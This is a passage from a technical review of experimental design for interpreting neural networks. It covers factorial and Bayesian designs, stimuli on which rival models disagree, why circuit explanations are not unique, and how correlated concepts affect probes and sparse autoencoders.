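A factorial design includes every combination of the factors' levels equally often, so the factors are uncorrelated. For sentiment and food, that means equal numbers of positive food texts, negative food texts, positive texts about other things and negative texts about other things. An auditor can do the same for truth and the concepts that usually accompany it.

The factorial design also uses every prompt to estimate every effect. Each estimate compares one half of the prompts with the other half, so its variance is 4σ²/N. A common alternative is to start from a baseline text and change one concept at a time. With five concepts, this splits the prompts into six groups, and each estimate compares only two of them. If the groups are equal in size, the variance of each estimated change is 12σ²/N. Changing one concept at a time therefore takes three times as many prompts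 for the same precision, and it cannot estimate interactions.

The drawback of a full factorial design is the number of combinations, or cells, it requires. With k yes-or-no concepts there are 2ᵏ cells, so five concepts need 32, ten need 1,024 and twenty need 1,048,576. Five concepts with four levels each also need 1,024. DiMattina and Zhang (2013), in *Adaptive stimulus optimization for sensory systems neuroscience*, conclude that this exponential growth makes a full factorial exploration impossible for complex stimuli.

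A fractional design keeps only some of the cells, at the price of confusing certain effects. With three concepts, an auditor can halve the eight cells by keeping only those where c₃ = c₁·c₂:

| Sentiment, c₁ | Food, c₂ | Formality, c₃ | c₂·c₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |

The last column is identical to the first, so the auditor's estimate of the effect of sentiment is actually β₁ + β₂₃, where β₂₃ is the joint effect of food and formality. A unit that responds only to that combination would look like a sentiment unit. Checking the correlations between pairs of concepts would not reveal this, because no two concepts are correlated.

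In larger fractions, effects are confused with interactions that are less likely to matter. For five concepts, keeping the 16 cells where c₅ = c₁·c₂·c₃·c₄ is enough to estimate the baseline, the five single effects and all ten pair effects, provided that no three or more concepts interact. For twenty concepts, a suitable choice of 64 cells can keep all twenty single effects separate from the pair effects. The 190 pair effects must then share 31 columns, so the auditor can tell that some pair interacts but often not which one. Language models can combine concepts in complicated ways, so assuming that interactions are absent is riskier than in, say, a fertiliser trial.

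Crossing also produces odd texts, such as a cheerful notice of a bankruptcy. If texts are odd when their two concepts clash, oddness depends on the product c₁·c₂. In a full factorial design, this product is uncorrelated with c₁ and c₂, so oddness doesn't distort the estimates of the two main effects, but it does distort the estimate of their interaction.

Unlike a factorial design, random assignment protects against confounding by concepts missing from the auditor's list. *Observable-Specific Validity Tests for Scientific AI* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026) simulates a response Y = 2Z − 3P plus a little noise, in which Z normally follows P closely. In the ordinary data, regressing Y on Z alone gives a slope of about −0.97, although raising Z raises Y. When Z is assigned at random, the slope is about 2, the correct value, even without measuring P. An auditor can do the same by flipping a coin to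 decide whether to rewrite each text as positive or negative. Sentiment is then unrelated, except by chance, to everything fixed before the coin toss, such as the topic or the original author, but it may still be related to whatever the rewriting changes, such as length.

### When the best input depends on the answer

In all these examples, the sensitivities gᵢ depend only on the prompts, so the auditor can work out the best design before taking any readings. Schoukens and Ljung note that this no longer holds when the output is a nonlinear function of the parameters. M then depends on the true parameter values, which the experiment is meant to estimate. Yang and colleagues met the same circularity when they designed inputs for ReLU networks.

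Suppose an auditor wants to find the severity t at which a model starts to refuse harmful requests, and the probability of a refusal at severity x is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(t − x))

The information about t from one request is p(1 − p). This is 0.25 at x = t and 0.0066 at five units from t, so the auditor gets as much information from one request at the threshold as from 38 requests at that distance. But the auditor would already have to know t to choose that request. Neuroscientists have the same difficulty with real neurons. *Adaptive Stimulus Design for Dynamic Recurrent Neural Network Models* gives the example of stimuli that evoke hardly any response and so lead to unreliable estimates.

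If a formula is linear in its parameters, the auditor can design the inputs in advance, even when the formula is nonlinear in its input. Schoukens and Ljung state that in such cases the best inputs concentrate on a few levels. For the earlier unit a·s + b·s³, with sentiment s between −1 and 1, the design with the largest determinant puts half of the prompts at s = ±1 and half at s = ±0.58. Reaching the same determinant with prompts spread evenly from −1 to 1 would take about 2.2 times as many prompts.

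The usual remedy for parameter dependence is to work in stages: run a first experiment, estimate the parameters, and design the next experiment as if the estimates were correct. If the first estimate of t is far off, however, the second batch of requests will cluster in the wrong place. Bayesian design avoids relying on a single estimate by averaging over everything the experimenter still considers possible. Its usual criterion, which *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026) traces to Lindley in 1956, is the expected information gain:

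EIG(x) = H(θ) − E_y[H(θ | y, x)]

H is the entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits, and E_y is the average over the readings y that input x might produce. The experimenter computes this number for each candidate input, uses the input with the best value, updates the probabilities and repeats.

Suppose an auditor has 16 equally likely explanations, so that H is 4 bits, and each prompt gives a yes-or-no result without noise. A prompt on which one explanation predicts "yes" and the other 15 predict "no" has an expected gain of 0.34 bits. A prompt that splits the explanations eight against eight gains 1 bit. Four prompts that each halve the remaining explanations identify the right one, whereas the guarantee in the section on nonlinear systems allowed up to 15 prompts. This method fails for the four-token trigger because no prompt contains anywhere near half of the possible strings.

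Gautheron, Jacoby and Harrison (2026) measured the benefit in tests of human ability in *Active Inference with People*. They ran two experiments, in simulation and with 200 participants in all. In the first, software chose each question by its expected information gain given the earlier answers, and needed 30–40% fewer questions than a fixed test. They say the main obstacle is that the updated probabilities and the expected gain are both hard to compute quickly. Choosing one input at a time can also miss the best sequence, because the best single input may not be part of it.

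### Inputs on which the candidates disagree

An experimenter with a handful of rival models can often skip most of this calculation by looking for inputs on which the models' predictions differ. Nee and colleagues show how much the choice of input can matter. One mechanism responds to an input x with x, the other with x/(1 + x), and each reading has a standard error of 0.3. At x = 1 the predictions are 1 and 0.5. At x = 0.05 they are 0.05 and 0.0476, a difference 210 times smaller. The number of readings needed to distinguish the mechanisms is inversely proportional to the square of the difference, so x = 0.05 requires 44,100 times as many readings as x = 1.

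Éltető, Stachenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*, use disagreement to discover a mechanism that nobody has written down in advance. Their targets are two small learning algorithms that repeatedly choose among options and receive a reward of 0 or 1. An experiment is a table that fixes in advance which choice will earn a reward at each step. From the data so far, the software trains many small recurrent networks under different penalties on complexity and keeps a few that predict well. It then searches for the table on which these networks would behave most differently. Its score is the average, over all pairs i and j, of

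(log-likelihood of i's simulated choices under i) − (log-likelihood of the same choices under j)

The search flips one entry of the table at a time, keeps each flip that raises the score, and starts again from 128 random tables. After each experiment, the software adds the results to the data and trains new networks.

After 100 experiments, the method recovered the correct graph of which variables influence which in all eight runs for both algorithms. With random rewards, this took 1,000 experiments. With drifting reward probabilities, a design that specialists use, it took 1,000 experiments for one algorithm and never succeeded for the other. Éltető and colleagues report that their method needs five to ten times fewer experiments overall. Some of the designs are easy to interpret. To distinguish a learning rate of 0.2 from one of 0.05, the table rewards one option for a while, then both,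 then the other, and omits a single reward partway through. That omission appeared in all ten repetitions of the search, because it makes the choice probabilities of the fast and slow learners diverge.

This experiment is the closest to an audit of those discussed here, since it recovers internal variables and checks them against a known answer. But the targets have only a few variables, and the class of small networks could represent them exactly.

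### Designed stimuli in neuroscience

Neuroscientists can record from a neuron only for a limited time, so they have good reason to use few stimuli. In *Automating the design of informative sequences of sensory stimuli*, Lewi, Schneider and colleagues (2010) tested information-based design on recordings from 11 neurons in the auditory midbrain of zebra finches. The birds had heard the songs of 20 other finches and 10 noise sounds, each about two seconds long. The model of each neuron had 1,589 parameters. Since the recordings already existed, the researchers could only choose the order in which to use them. At each step they picked the 50-millisecond segment with the highest estimated information and updated the model with the neuron's recorded response.

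When the same segments were presented in shuffled order, reaching the same accuracy took about three times as much data. For predicting responses to song, the ratio ranged from 1.6 to 6.3 across neurons. Lewi and colleagues expect a larger benefit when the experimenter can choose from sounds the birds have not already heard. In a separate simulation, they optimised the distribution of random sounds instead. Updating the design every 200 time steps worked better than ordinary random noise, but updating it only every 2,000 steps brought no major improvement.

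Other studies compare whole models of perception. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, point out that accurate image classifiers must mostly agree on images like those in their training data, even if they rely on different features. They imagine a network that distinguishes pets from wild animals by traces of the camera, because owners photograph pets with phones and professionals photograph wildlife with better equipment. On ordinary photographs it could look as humanlike as a network that recognises the animals. To expose such differences, they synthesised images on which two models confidently disagree. In its simplest form, the score that they maximised is

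min{p_A(7), p_B(3)}

where p_A(7) is the probability that model A assigns to the image being a 7, and p_B(3) is the probability that model B assigns to its being a 3. The minimum is high only if both models are confident. Whatever a person then sees in the image, at least one of the models is wrong about it.

In a comparison of nine models of handwritten digits, 30 people judged 720 such images and 100 ordinary ones. The model that best predicted their judgments learns what each digit looks like, rather than only how to label it. None of the models fully explained the judgments.

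A later experiment compared designed stimuli directly with two alternatives. Golan, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli*, trained six networks of the same architecture on different tasks and asked which best predicts how different two faces look to people. Three groups of 30 people each judged 72 pairs of computer-generated faces:

| Set of faces | How the researchers chose the pairs | Did one network beat all the others? |
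|---|---|---|
| Random | Drawn at random from the face generator | No |
| Systematic | Differences spread evenly from none to the maximum | No |
| Controversial | Optimised so that the networks' predictions differ | Yes, a network trained to recover the generator's settings from the image |

A second controversial set gave the same result. A careful experimenter might design the systematic set by intuition, and people's judgments of it were highly reliable. All six networks predicted those judgments almost as well as the variation between people allowed. Varying the stimuli along an obvious dimension therefore raised the scores without making them more informative. Golan and colleagues acknowledge that the winning network had an advantage, because its training used the same face generator that produced the stimuli.

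*An Information-Theoretic Framework for Optimizing Experimental Design to Distinguish Probabilistic Neural Codes* (Kuo and Walker, 2026) considers two theories of what early sensory neurons encode about a stimulus, such as the angle of a line. The first is that they encode the likelihood, meaning how well each possible angle accounts for what the eye receives. The second is that they encode the posterior, which combines the likelihood with prior expectations about which angles are common. To distinguish the theories, the experimenter trains an animal in two contexts with different distributions of angles and checks whether the same line evokes different responses, as the second theory predicts.

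If the two distributions are identical, both theories predict the same responses. If they do not overlap, the animal never sees a line in both contexts, so its responses to the same line cannot be compared. The best pair overlaps partially. To find it, Kuo and Walker derive a formula for the accuracy an ideal decoder is expected to lose when it reads one kind of code from neurons that use the other. In simulations, the formula accurately predicted how differently the two decoders perform. Kuo and Walker also analysed existing recordings and found that experiments with a single context cannot show which theory is right. The designed experiment has not yet been done on real neurons.

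A stimulus that provokes the strongest response may not be informative. DiMattina and Zhang describe a neuron that is sensitive to one property of a stimulus and indifferent to another. Its response is equally strong along a ridge of stimuli that share the best value of the first property but vary in the second, so finding one point on the ridge doesn't show which property matters. Researchers face the same problem when they name a sparse autoencoder's features from the texts that activate them most strongly. If the top texts for a feature are all positive restaurant reviews, the feature could be responding to the praise or to the subject of restaurants.

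### When every candidate is wrong

All these methods compute information relative to a set of models that the experimenter supplies. Schoukens and Ljung warn that design based only on the information matrix is unsuitable when errors in the form of the model dominate the noise. In that case, they advise choosing inputs that reflect how people will later use the model, so that its errors stay small in that use.

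The sentiment unit shows why. Suppose its activation is s³, but the auditor assumes that it is proportional to s and fits z = a·s. For this formula, the most informative prompts are the most extreme ones, s = ±1. The fitted slope depends entirely on the choice of prompts:

| Prompts | Fitted slope a |
|---|---|
| Only s = −1 and s = 1 | 1 |
| Spread evenly from −1 to 1 | 0.6 |
| Spread evenly from −0.5 to 0.5 | 0.15 |

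The "optimal" prompts give a perfect linear fit because s³ = s at both levels, but the slope of 1 is almost seven times too high for mild opinions.

The same problem arises if the auditor adds a cubic term. At the four levels that are best for fitting a·s + b·s³, a unit that computes s⁵ produces the same readings as −⅓·s + 1⅓·s³. The auditor would again see a perfect fit, but for a mildly positive text with s = 0.3, the fitted formula gives an activation of −0.06 when the true value is 0.002. A few prompts at levels that the optimal design leaves out would expose the error.

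A model can also be inaccurate on new inputs even when the data used to fit it covers their range. Schoukens and Ljung fitted a model to data from an oscillator with a nonlinear spring, then tested it on two signals with almost the same maximum size and frequency content. The errors were much larger for one signal because it drove the oscillator's internal state into regions that neither the other signal nor the fitting data had reached. They add that the usual formulas understate the uncertainty of the estimates when the form of the model is wrong, and they recommend measuring that uncertainty by repeating the experiment with different inputs. An auditor can do the same with new sets of texts.

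Adaptive designs can do worse than random ones, because a wrong model influences which data are collected next. Éltető and colleagues cite work in cognitive science by Musslick and colleagues that found cases of this, in which adaptive experiments sampled too narrowly because the models guiding them were wrong. They note that complex targets and restrictive sets of models make this more likely. Both conditions apply to an auditor with three simple hypotheses about a language model. The software in *ATLAS* partly reduces this risk by starting with two random experiments and choosing its models more loosely while they still predict poorly. An auditor could likewise keep a fixed share of prompts random throughout.

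An auditor who wants to know both which concept a unit responds to and how often a detector will be wrong needs two sets of prompts. Prompts that cross sentiment with topic are better for the first purpose, and prompts that follow Schoukens and Ljung's advice to match later use are better for the second. The two sets differ because sentiment and topic are correlated in real text.

### Use on language models

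There appears to be no published study that chooses prompts by their expected information gain to identify a language model's internal variables. Researchers have combined Bayesian design with language models mainly to help the models gather information about other things, as in *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* and *BED-LLM* (2025). In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), a model states its beliefs about a scientific question, and a separate calculation uses them to choose the experiment with the highest expected information gain. The first experiment chosen this way yielded about 2.5 times as much information as the best result from asking a leading model to choose, although the two approaches were statistically tied on one dataset.

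One likely reason for the gap is that an auditor can easily run another 10,000 prompts, so a threefold saving matters less than it does to someone recording from a live bird. Another is that calculating expected information gain requires a formula for the probability of each possible reading under each explanation, and explanations such as "this feature represents deception" rarely come with one. Running more prompts doesn't help, however, when the concepts are perfectly correlated, so an auditor has more to gain from crossing concepts and looking for disagreement than from saving prompts.

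It would be simple to search for inputs on which probes disagree. Golan and colleagues note in *Controversial stimuli* that an experimenter can search a large collection for suitable stimuli instead of synthesising them. This suits text because tokens can't change gradually. Suppose two probes for the same yes-or-no concept agree on 99% of a pool of 100,000 labelled prompts, and probe A is right in 60% of the cases where they differ. A random sample of 1,000 prompts contains about ten disagreements, and a six-to-four split is almost no evidence of which probe is better. Collecting all 1,000 disagreements in the pool gives a split of about 600 to 400, which leaves little doubt.

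Across the whole pool, though, the two probes differ in accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. Golan, Guo and colleagues make a similar point about their face stimuli, and use accuracy on controversial stimuli to compare models, not to measure how good any of them is. If the pool itself contains a perfect correlation, both probes may also have learned the wrong concept, in which case they will agree on every prompt where the auditor needed them to differ.

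## Complete enumeration in small networks

The methods so far all rely on finding inputs on which rival explanations disagree. In a small enough network, an auditor can run every possible input. A logic function of two yes-or-no variables has only four possible inputs, so if several explanations fit a network on all four, more inputs can't help to choose between them. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained many networks to compute such functions and enumerated possible explanations of each network.

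The networks had two inputs, two hidden layers of k units and n outputs, with k from 2 to 5 and n from 1 to 6. Each output had to reproduce a logic gate such as AND, OR or XOR ("exclusive or"), which is 1 when exactly one of its inputs is 1. An explanation consisted of a set of logic gates that together produce the output, and a place in the network for each gate.

### Two search strategies

Méloux and colleagues tested two strategies that researchers also use on larger models. One, a circuit-first search, tries deleting every combination of units and connections and keeps each circuit that still gives the right output on all inputs. It then interprets each circuit by choosing a threshold for each unit, so that activations above the threshold count as 1 and those below it count as 0. An interpretation passes if each unit's value always matches the output of a logic gate applied to the values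 of the units that feed it.

An algorithm-first search starts from a formula, such as "A or B, and not both", and looks for units that could hold its intermediate results. The researcher tests these units with activation patching and makes the corresponding replacement in the formula. The interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of input pairs on which the network and the formula then give the same output. Four inputs make 16 ordered pairs, and Méloux and colleagues required the outputs to match on all of them (an IIA of 1) for every intermediate result.

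They report two XOR networks in detail, each with two hidden layers of three units:

| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits that reproduce XOR | 85 | 59 |
| Interpretations of those circuits | 45,543 | 114,230 |
| Formulas tested | 2, chosen by hand | 56 |
| Formulas that passed | 2 | 4 |
| Ways to place them in the network | 159 | 12 |

Some of this variety is only notation. The four formulas that passed in the second network form two pairs, and the formulas in each pair differ only in which value of a unit counts as 1. For example, "at least one input is 1, and not both" is the same computation as "not (both or neither)". Merging the pairs leaves two formulas and six placements. These still differ in substance, because either of two units can compute OR, and one formula has an extra step that never changes the result.

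Larger networks had many more explanations. As k increased from 2 to 5, the median number among networks with at least one rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement of a formula. The circuit-first figures are underestimates because this part of the study skipped circuits that kept 70% or more of the network.

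The number of explanations also depended on training. Networks trained to compute several gates at once had fewer, although the decline stopped at about four gates. Méloux and colleagues also trained 100 networks on unequal mixtures of the four inputs. Less balanced mixtures led to more working circuits but did not significantly change the number of formulas that passed the patching test.

### Two explanations that agree on every input

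A smaller network, worked by hand, shows where the ambiguity comes from. It computes the XOR of a and b with three hidden units:

p = max(0, 1 − a − b)

q = max(0, 1 − a − b)

r = a + b

output = 2 − p − q − r

An output above 0.5 counts as 1.

| Inputs a, b | p | q | r | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Let Z be 1 when both inputs are 0, and let the auditor read it from p. Let T be 1 when both inputs are 1, and let the auditor read it from r, counting 2 as 1 and anything lower as 0. Two explanations of the output are:

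- It is 1 when Z and T are both 0.
- It is 1 when Z and T are equal.

Both give the right output on every input. They disagree only when Z and T are both 1, which no input can produce. The task has only four inputs, and they do not produce every combination of the internal variables. The network would also accept an input such as 0.3, but an explanation made of logic gates does not cover it.

The same thing happens in the networks that Méloux and colleagues trained. One circuit in their second network has 24 interpretations. In eight of these, the two units that feed the output always have opposite values, so the output gate could copy one unit, negate the other, or combine them in either of two ways.

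Patching can create the missing combination. If the auditor runs the hand-built network on (1, 1) but copies in p from a run on (0, 0), then p = 1, q = 0 and r = 2, and the output is −1, which counts as 0. The second explanation predicts 1, so the auditor can reject it.

However, patching does not determine whether Z is in unit p or in unit q, which is a copy of p. Copying either unit from (0, 0) into a run on (0, 1) changes the output from 1 to 0, as the explanation predicts. Both placements pass all 16 patches of Z and all 16 of T, so both have an IIA of 1. But each placement leaves out a unit that the network needs. Removing either p or q makes the network output 1 on (0, 0), which is wrong. The patching test misses this because it never patches the unit that the explanation omits. The circuit test detects the omission, so an auditor who applies both tests is left with fewer explanations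 than one who applies either alone.

The weights specify this network's arithmetic exactly. The ambiguity appears only when the auditor replaces the numbers with yes-or-no variables to simplify the account.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proves a similar result for a model in which two units copy the input and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Three circuits predict the output correctly for every input, one with each unit alone and one with both. Setting one unit to 1 while the input is 0 makes the output 1, which a circuit without that unit fails to predict. Testing each unit this way leaves only the circuit with both. If at least one candidate is exactly right, adding tests can shrink the equivalence class but not enlarge it. But in a large network, redundant pathways may operate only in some contexts, and an auditor does not know beforehand which interventions will distinguish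 them.

### Limits on the mapping

In language models, a variable is often spread over many units. Researchers therefore look for an alignment map, a reversible function that turns the activations into new coordinates. They patch one coordinate, convert the result back into activations and run the rest of the model. They train the map so that the patched model's outputs match those of a proposed algorithm.

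Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the map can be any reversible function, any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves it. The proof also assumes that:

- the possible inputs form a countable set, as texts do
- different inputs always give different activations in every layer
- some activation in every layer can produce each output
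- the network has enough units, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's steps.

If every input produces a different activation, each activation contains all the information about its input. An unrestricted map can therefore compute what the algorithm would do and produce an activation that makes the network give the matching output. The map then does the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

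Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps. On a task that compares two pairs of vectors, a flexible map reached an IIA above 80% even in small networks with random weights. They also tested sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which a model should complete with "Juana". Flexible maps fitted an algorithm for this task almost perfectly to untrained Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The largest of these models began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but the most flexible map fitted the algorithm to it almost perfectly at every step. With linear maps, the fit followed the model's progress more closely.

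The maps failed on test sentences with names that had not appeared in the training sentences, which exposed the problem. An auditor can repeat this check with new names or topics, and can also test whether the same method "finds" the algorithm in a network with random weights.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) accepts that if the translation between system and algorithm is unconstrained, causal tests do not rule out trivial cases in which any system counts as implementing any computation. Philosophers had expected the tests to rule these cases out. Restricting the translation to linear functions removes this general result, but it also builds in an assumption about how the network represents things.

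*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that linear maps can mislead too. In its hypothetical example, a language model has an added unit that records the gender of a sentence's subject and has no outgoing connections. The unit's value is −2 for "man" and 2 for "woman". Another direction, which controls whether the next verb is "is" or "are", has the value −1 for singular subjects, so the two sentences have activations (−2, −1) and (2, −1). Patching in the "woman" sentence's component along the diagonal between the two directions moves the "man" sentence by (2, 2), to (0, 1), and the verb becomes plural. The patch makes gender seem to control the verb, although nothing in the model uses the gender unit.

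Ordinary inputs expose this case, because the unpatched model still writes "is" after "The woman next to the counter". But the paper also reports finding such features in pretrained models, on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, with linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations.

### A preference for simplicity

An auditor might choose the simplest explanation that passes. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, show that "simplest" has several meanings. Their example combines six components by XOR:

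v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ XOR x₂, v₆ = 0

Equal components cancel in pairs, so the output is x₂. All the circuits below reproduce it on every input:

| Type of minimal circuit | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one particular component breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅ |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any one or more components breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
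| Cardinally minimal | No working circuit has fewer components | v₁ |

A search that removes one component at a time can stop at v₁, v₂ and v₃, even though v₂ and v₃ could be removed together without harm. Five circuits are subset-minimal: v₁ alone, and each copy of x₁ paired with each copy of x₁ XOR x₂. The circuit with only v₁ has the fewest components, but it does not fully explain the network, because changing v₂ alone flips the output.

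A preference for simplicity doesn't help us choose between units such as p and q. Swapping them leaves the network unchanged, as with the weight symmetries described earlier, so any rule that treats units alike must rank the two placements equally. Méloux and colleagues found that sparsity did not single out one explanation in their experiments, and they question whether one extra unit is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation.

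### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Researchers often write about "the circuit" for a task, as Méloux and colleagues show with examples. This suits a realist view, on which a network implements one particular algorithm that researchers must find. A realist who finds several incompatible accounts needs evidence that rules out all but one. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria for this purpose, such as requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states and to give a causal justification for anything it leaves out.

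On the pragmatic view, an explanation only has to help people predict and control what the network does. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics use different terms but predict the same experimental results, and physicists use both. Méloux and colleagues cite a dispute over patches that may work through pathways the model does not normally use. Defenders of the method replied that its explanations still allow prediction and control, but this answers the objection only for someone who wants nothing else from an explanation.

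In the hand-built network, an auditor who only wants to change the output by patching Z can use either p or q, but an engineer who believes that Z is in p and deletes q as unused will break the network. The pragmatic view is therefore safe only for uses that someone has tested, and readers of an audit report may have other uses in mind. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) examines explanations that a company files with a regulator. It varies seven choices in the analysis and finds that the resulting circuits are not functionally interchangeable, so in that setting it matters which circuit the company files. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting the whole equivalence class instead of one member, a recommendation that both a realist and a pragmatist could accept.

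Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose counting two interpretations as one if they are equivalent, meaning that every network that implements one also implements the other. By this standard, it makes no difference whether Z is in p or q, or which value of a unit counts as 1. The two rules for the output remain distinct because they give different outputs when Z and T are both 1.

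The method compares two models without requiring a description of what either one computes. It alters parts of each model outside that model's circuit, which produces variants that should share the original's interpretation. It then checks whether a variant's activations resemble those of its original more than those of the other model. The score is 1 if they do so only half the time and 0 if they always do.

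Sun and Toneva tested this on six hand-coded ways to check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, with 100 variants of each. Four of the algorithms sort the list and two count its entries. The average score was 0.43 among the sorting algorithms but 0.01 between sorting and counting. They also compared GPT-2 and Pythia models, which earlier research had found to use different circuits to complete sentences like the one about Juana. Scores averaged 0.13 between the two families, 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other. A high score between a small model and a larger one suggests that an explanation of the small model also holds for the larger one, but an auditor still has to find that explanation.

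### From toy networks to language models

One network with two valid explanations proves that the acceptance criteria do not guarantee uniqueness. The counts are weak evidence of how often the problem occurs in language models, which have a different architecture and learn from vast, varied data. Wider networks had more explanations, but networks trained on several tasks had fewer. The enumeration also covered only explanations made of logic gates, and a different vocabulary could produce more or less ambiguity.

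Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale must show why. They trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and examined its last layers, of sizes 3, 3, 3 and 1. These layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. If the earlier layers contain even one valid circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that circuits are also not unique in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

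*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) reports a limited enumeration in three pretrained models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. The prompts were two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to its hero, Simba, and then to the villain, Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and patched all 4,096 subsets of them with values from a prompt that asked only for the first step. Patching all 12 made the model prefer the first-step answer in 28 of 32 cases. In 17 of those 28, two non-overlapping subsets each had the same effect. This was more common when the model was less confident of its original answer.

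In a separate test on a smaller model, Yavuz found 12 neurons whose removal cut the model's preference for the correct capital city by 27%, while removing random neurons had almost no effect. Replacing the 12 neurons' activations with those from questions about other capitals changed almost nothing, because the activations hardly varied between questions. Comparing different questions revealed this lack of variation, which trying every subset of the neurons could not have done.

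## Experiments that set the correlation between concepts

Experimenters who write their own input texts can decide how often two concepts occur together. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) did this in *From Isolation to Entanglement* with a probabilistic grammar, a set of rules that builds sentences by random choices. The grammar produced more than 382,000 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences, each labeled for four concepts: voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is labeled active, present, positive and science.

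Mueller and colleagues set the correlation between positive sentiment and the science domain in their training text at several levels from 0 to 1. At each level, they trained probes and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on activations from the language models Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, then tested them on sentences in which four concepts, including sentiment and domain, vary independently. Only the text used to train the probes and SAEs changed between levels; the language models themselves stayed the same.

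The comparison covered four kinds of SAE. ReLU SAEs are the standard type described earlier. Top-K SAEs keep only the k strongest features for each activation. SpADE can represent concepts that occupy irregular regions of activation space. Sparse shift autoencoders learn from the differences between pairs of texts. The comparison also included public SAEs that other researchers had trained on large collections of natural text.

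### The mean correlation coefficient

The main score is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), where 1 is perfect. For each concept value, such as "past tense", the experimenter finds the feature whose activation correlates most strongly with the label in the training sentences, then computes that feature's correlation with the label in the test sentences. The MCC averages these test correlations within each concept, then across concepts.

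Suppose a feature equals T + αN, where T is the target concept and N is an unwanted one that varies independently and by the same amount. Its correlation with T is

1 / √(1 + α²)

With α = 0.5, the MCC is 0.89, whereas the same feature had an AUROC of 1 in Klein's example. Contamination that leaves the AUROC unchanged therefore lowers the MCC, but only slightly. A feature with α = 0.2 scores 0.98, and one that mixes the two concepts equally still scores 0.71.

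The score also depends on the test sentences. If the concepts have a correlation of ρ there too, the equal mixture scores √((1 + ρ)/2), which is 0.97 at ρ = 0.9. In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) prove that the MCC approaches 1 for mixed features when the concepts are highly correlated. They also show that it rises by chance when there are many features and few texts. Among m random features, the best match to a label over n texts has a correlation of about √(2·ln(m)/n), or 0.43 for 10,000 features and 100 texts. Mueller and colleagues avoid both problems by scoring each feature on separate sentences in which the concepts are uncorrelated.

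### Where each method starts to degrade

| Method | Needs labels | Effect of correlation in the training text | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probes | Yes | Roughly constant up to 0.5, then falls | Highest by a wide margin |
| SpADE | No | Roughly constant up to 0.5, then falls | Below sparse shift autoencoders |
| Sparse shift autoencoders | No | Constant up to 1.0, according to Mueller and colleagues | Highest without labels |

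Mueller and colleagues report that most methods perform worse when the correlation between concepts exceeds 0.5. Top-K SAEs also did well overall, though less well on positive sentiment. In a second experiment, which correlated the past tense with the passive voice, the probes still scored highest, but their performance dropped sharply once the correlation reached 0.9.

The public SAEs scored about as well as the best ordinary SAEs trained on the generated sentences, and far better on the past tense. Mueller and colleagues infer that researchers with enough text may not need to curate it for particular concepts. That is plausible for tense, which varies across all kinds of contexts in natural text, but less so for concepts that rarely occur apart, such as a statement being false and its speaker intending to deceive.

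Surprisingly, probes degrade even before the correlation is nearly complete. At a correlation of 0.9, each estimate needs about five times as many prompts as it would without correlation. But even a small share of this large dataset contains thousands of sentences in which the two labels differ, so a shortage of data is unlikely to be the cause. A more likely cause is that training favours some directions over others, which whitening, discussed below, is meant to correct.

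The SAEs' scores were well below 1 even without correlation. To find out why, Mueller and colleagues measured how many concepts each feature helps to predict and how many features it takes to predict each concept. Most features were specific to one concept, but each concept was spread over many features, and probes limited to a set number of SAE features kept improving until that number reached at least ten. An auditor who looks for a single sentiment feature would therefore miss much of what the SAE has learned about sentiment.

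### The result at a correlation of 1

The constant score of the sparse shift autoencoders needs explaining, because Mueller and colleagues note that no method can separate two completely correlated concepts without further assumptions. They say the theory behind the autoencoders predicts the constant score, but that theory, from Joshi and colleagues, covers correlated concepts only if they do not always change together.

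The way the MCC is computed also limits what is possible. If two labels are identical in the training sentences, the same feature will be the best match for both. In the test sentences the two concepts are independent, so that feature's correlations with them, r₁ and r₂, must satisfy

r₁² + r₂² ≤ 1

When the labels are identical, the two scores can therefore average at most 0.71. If their average was higher at lower correlations, it would have to fall to 0.71 or below.

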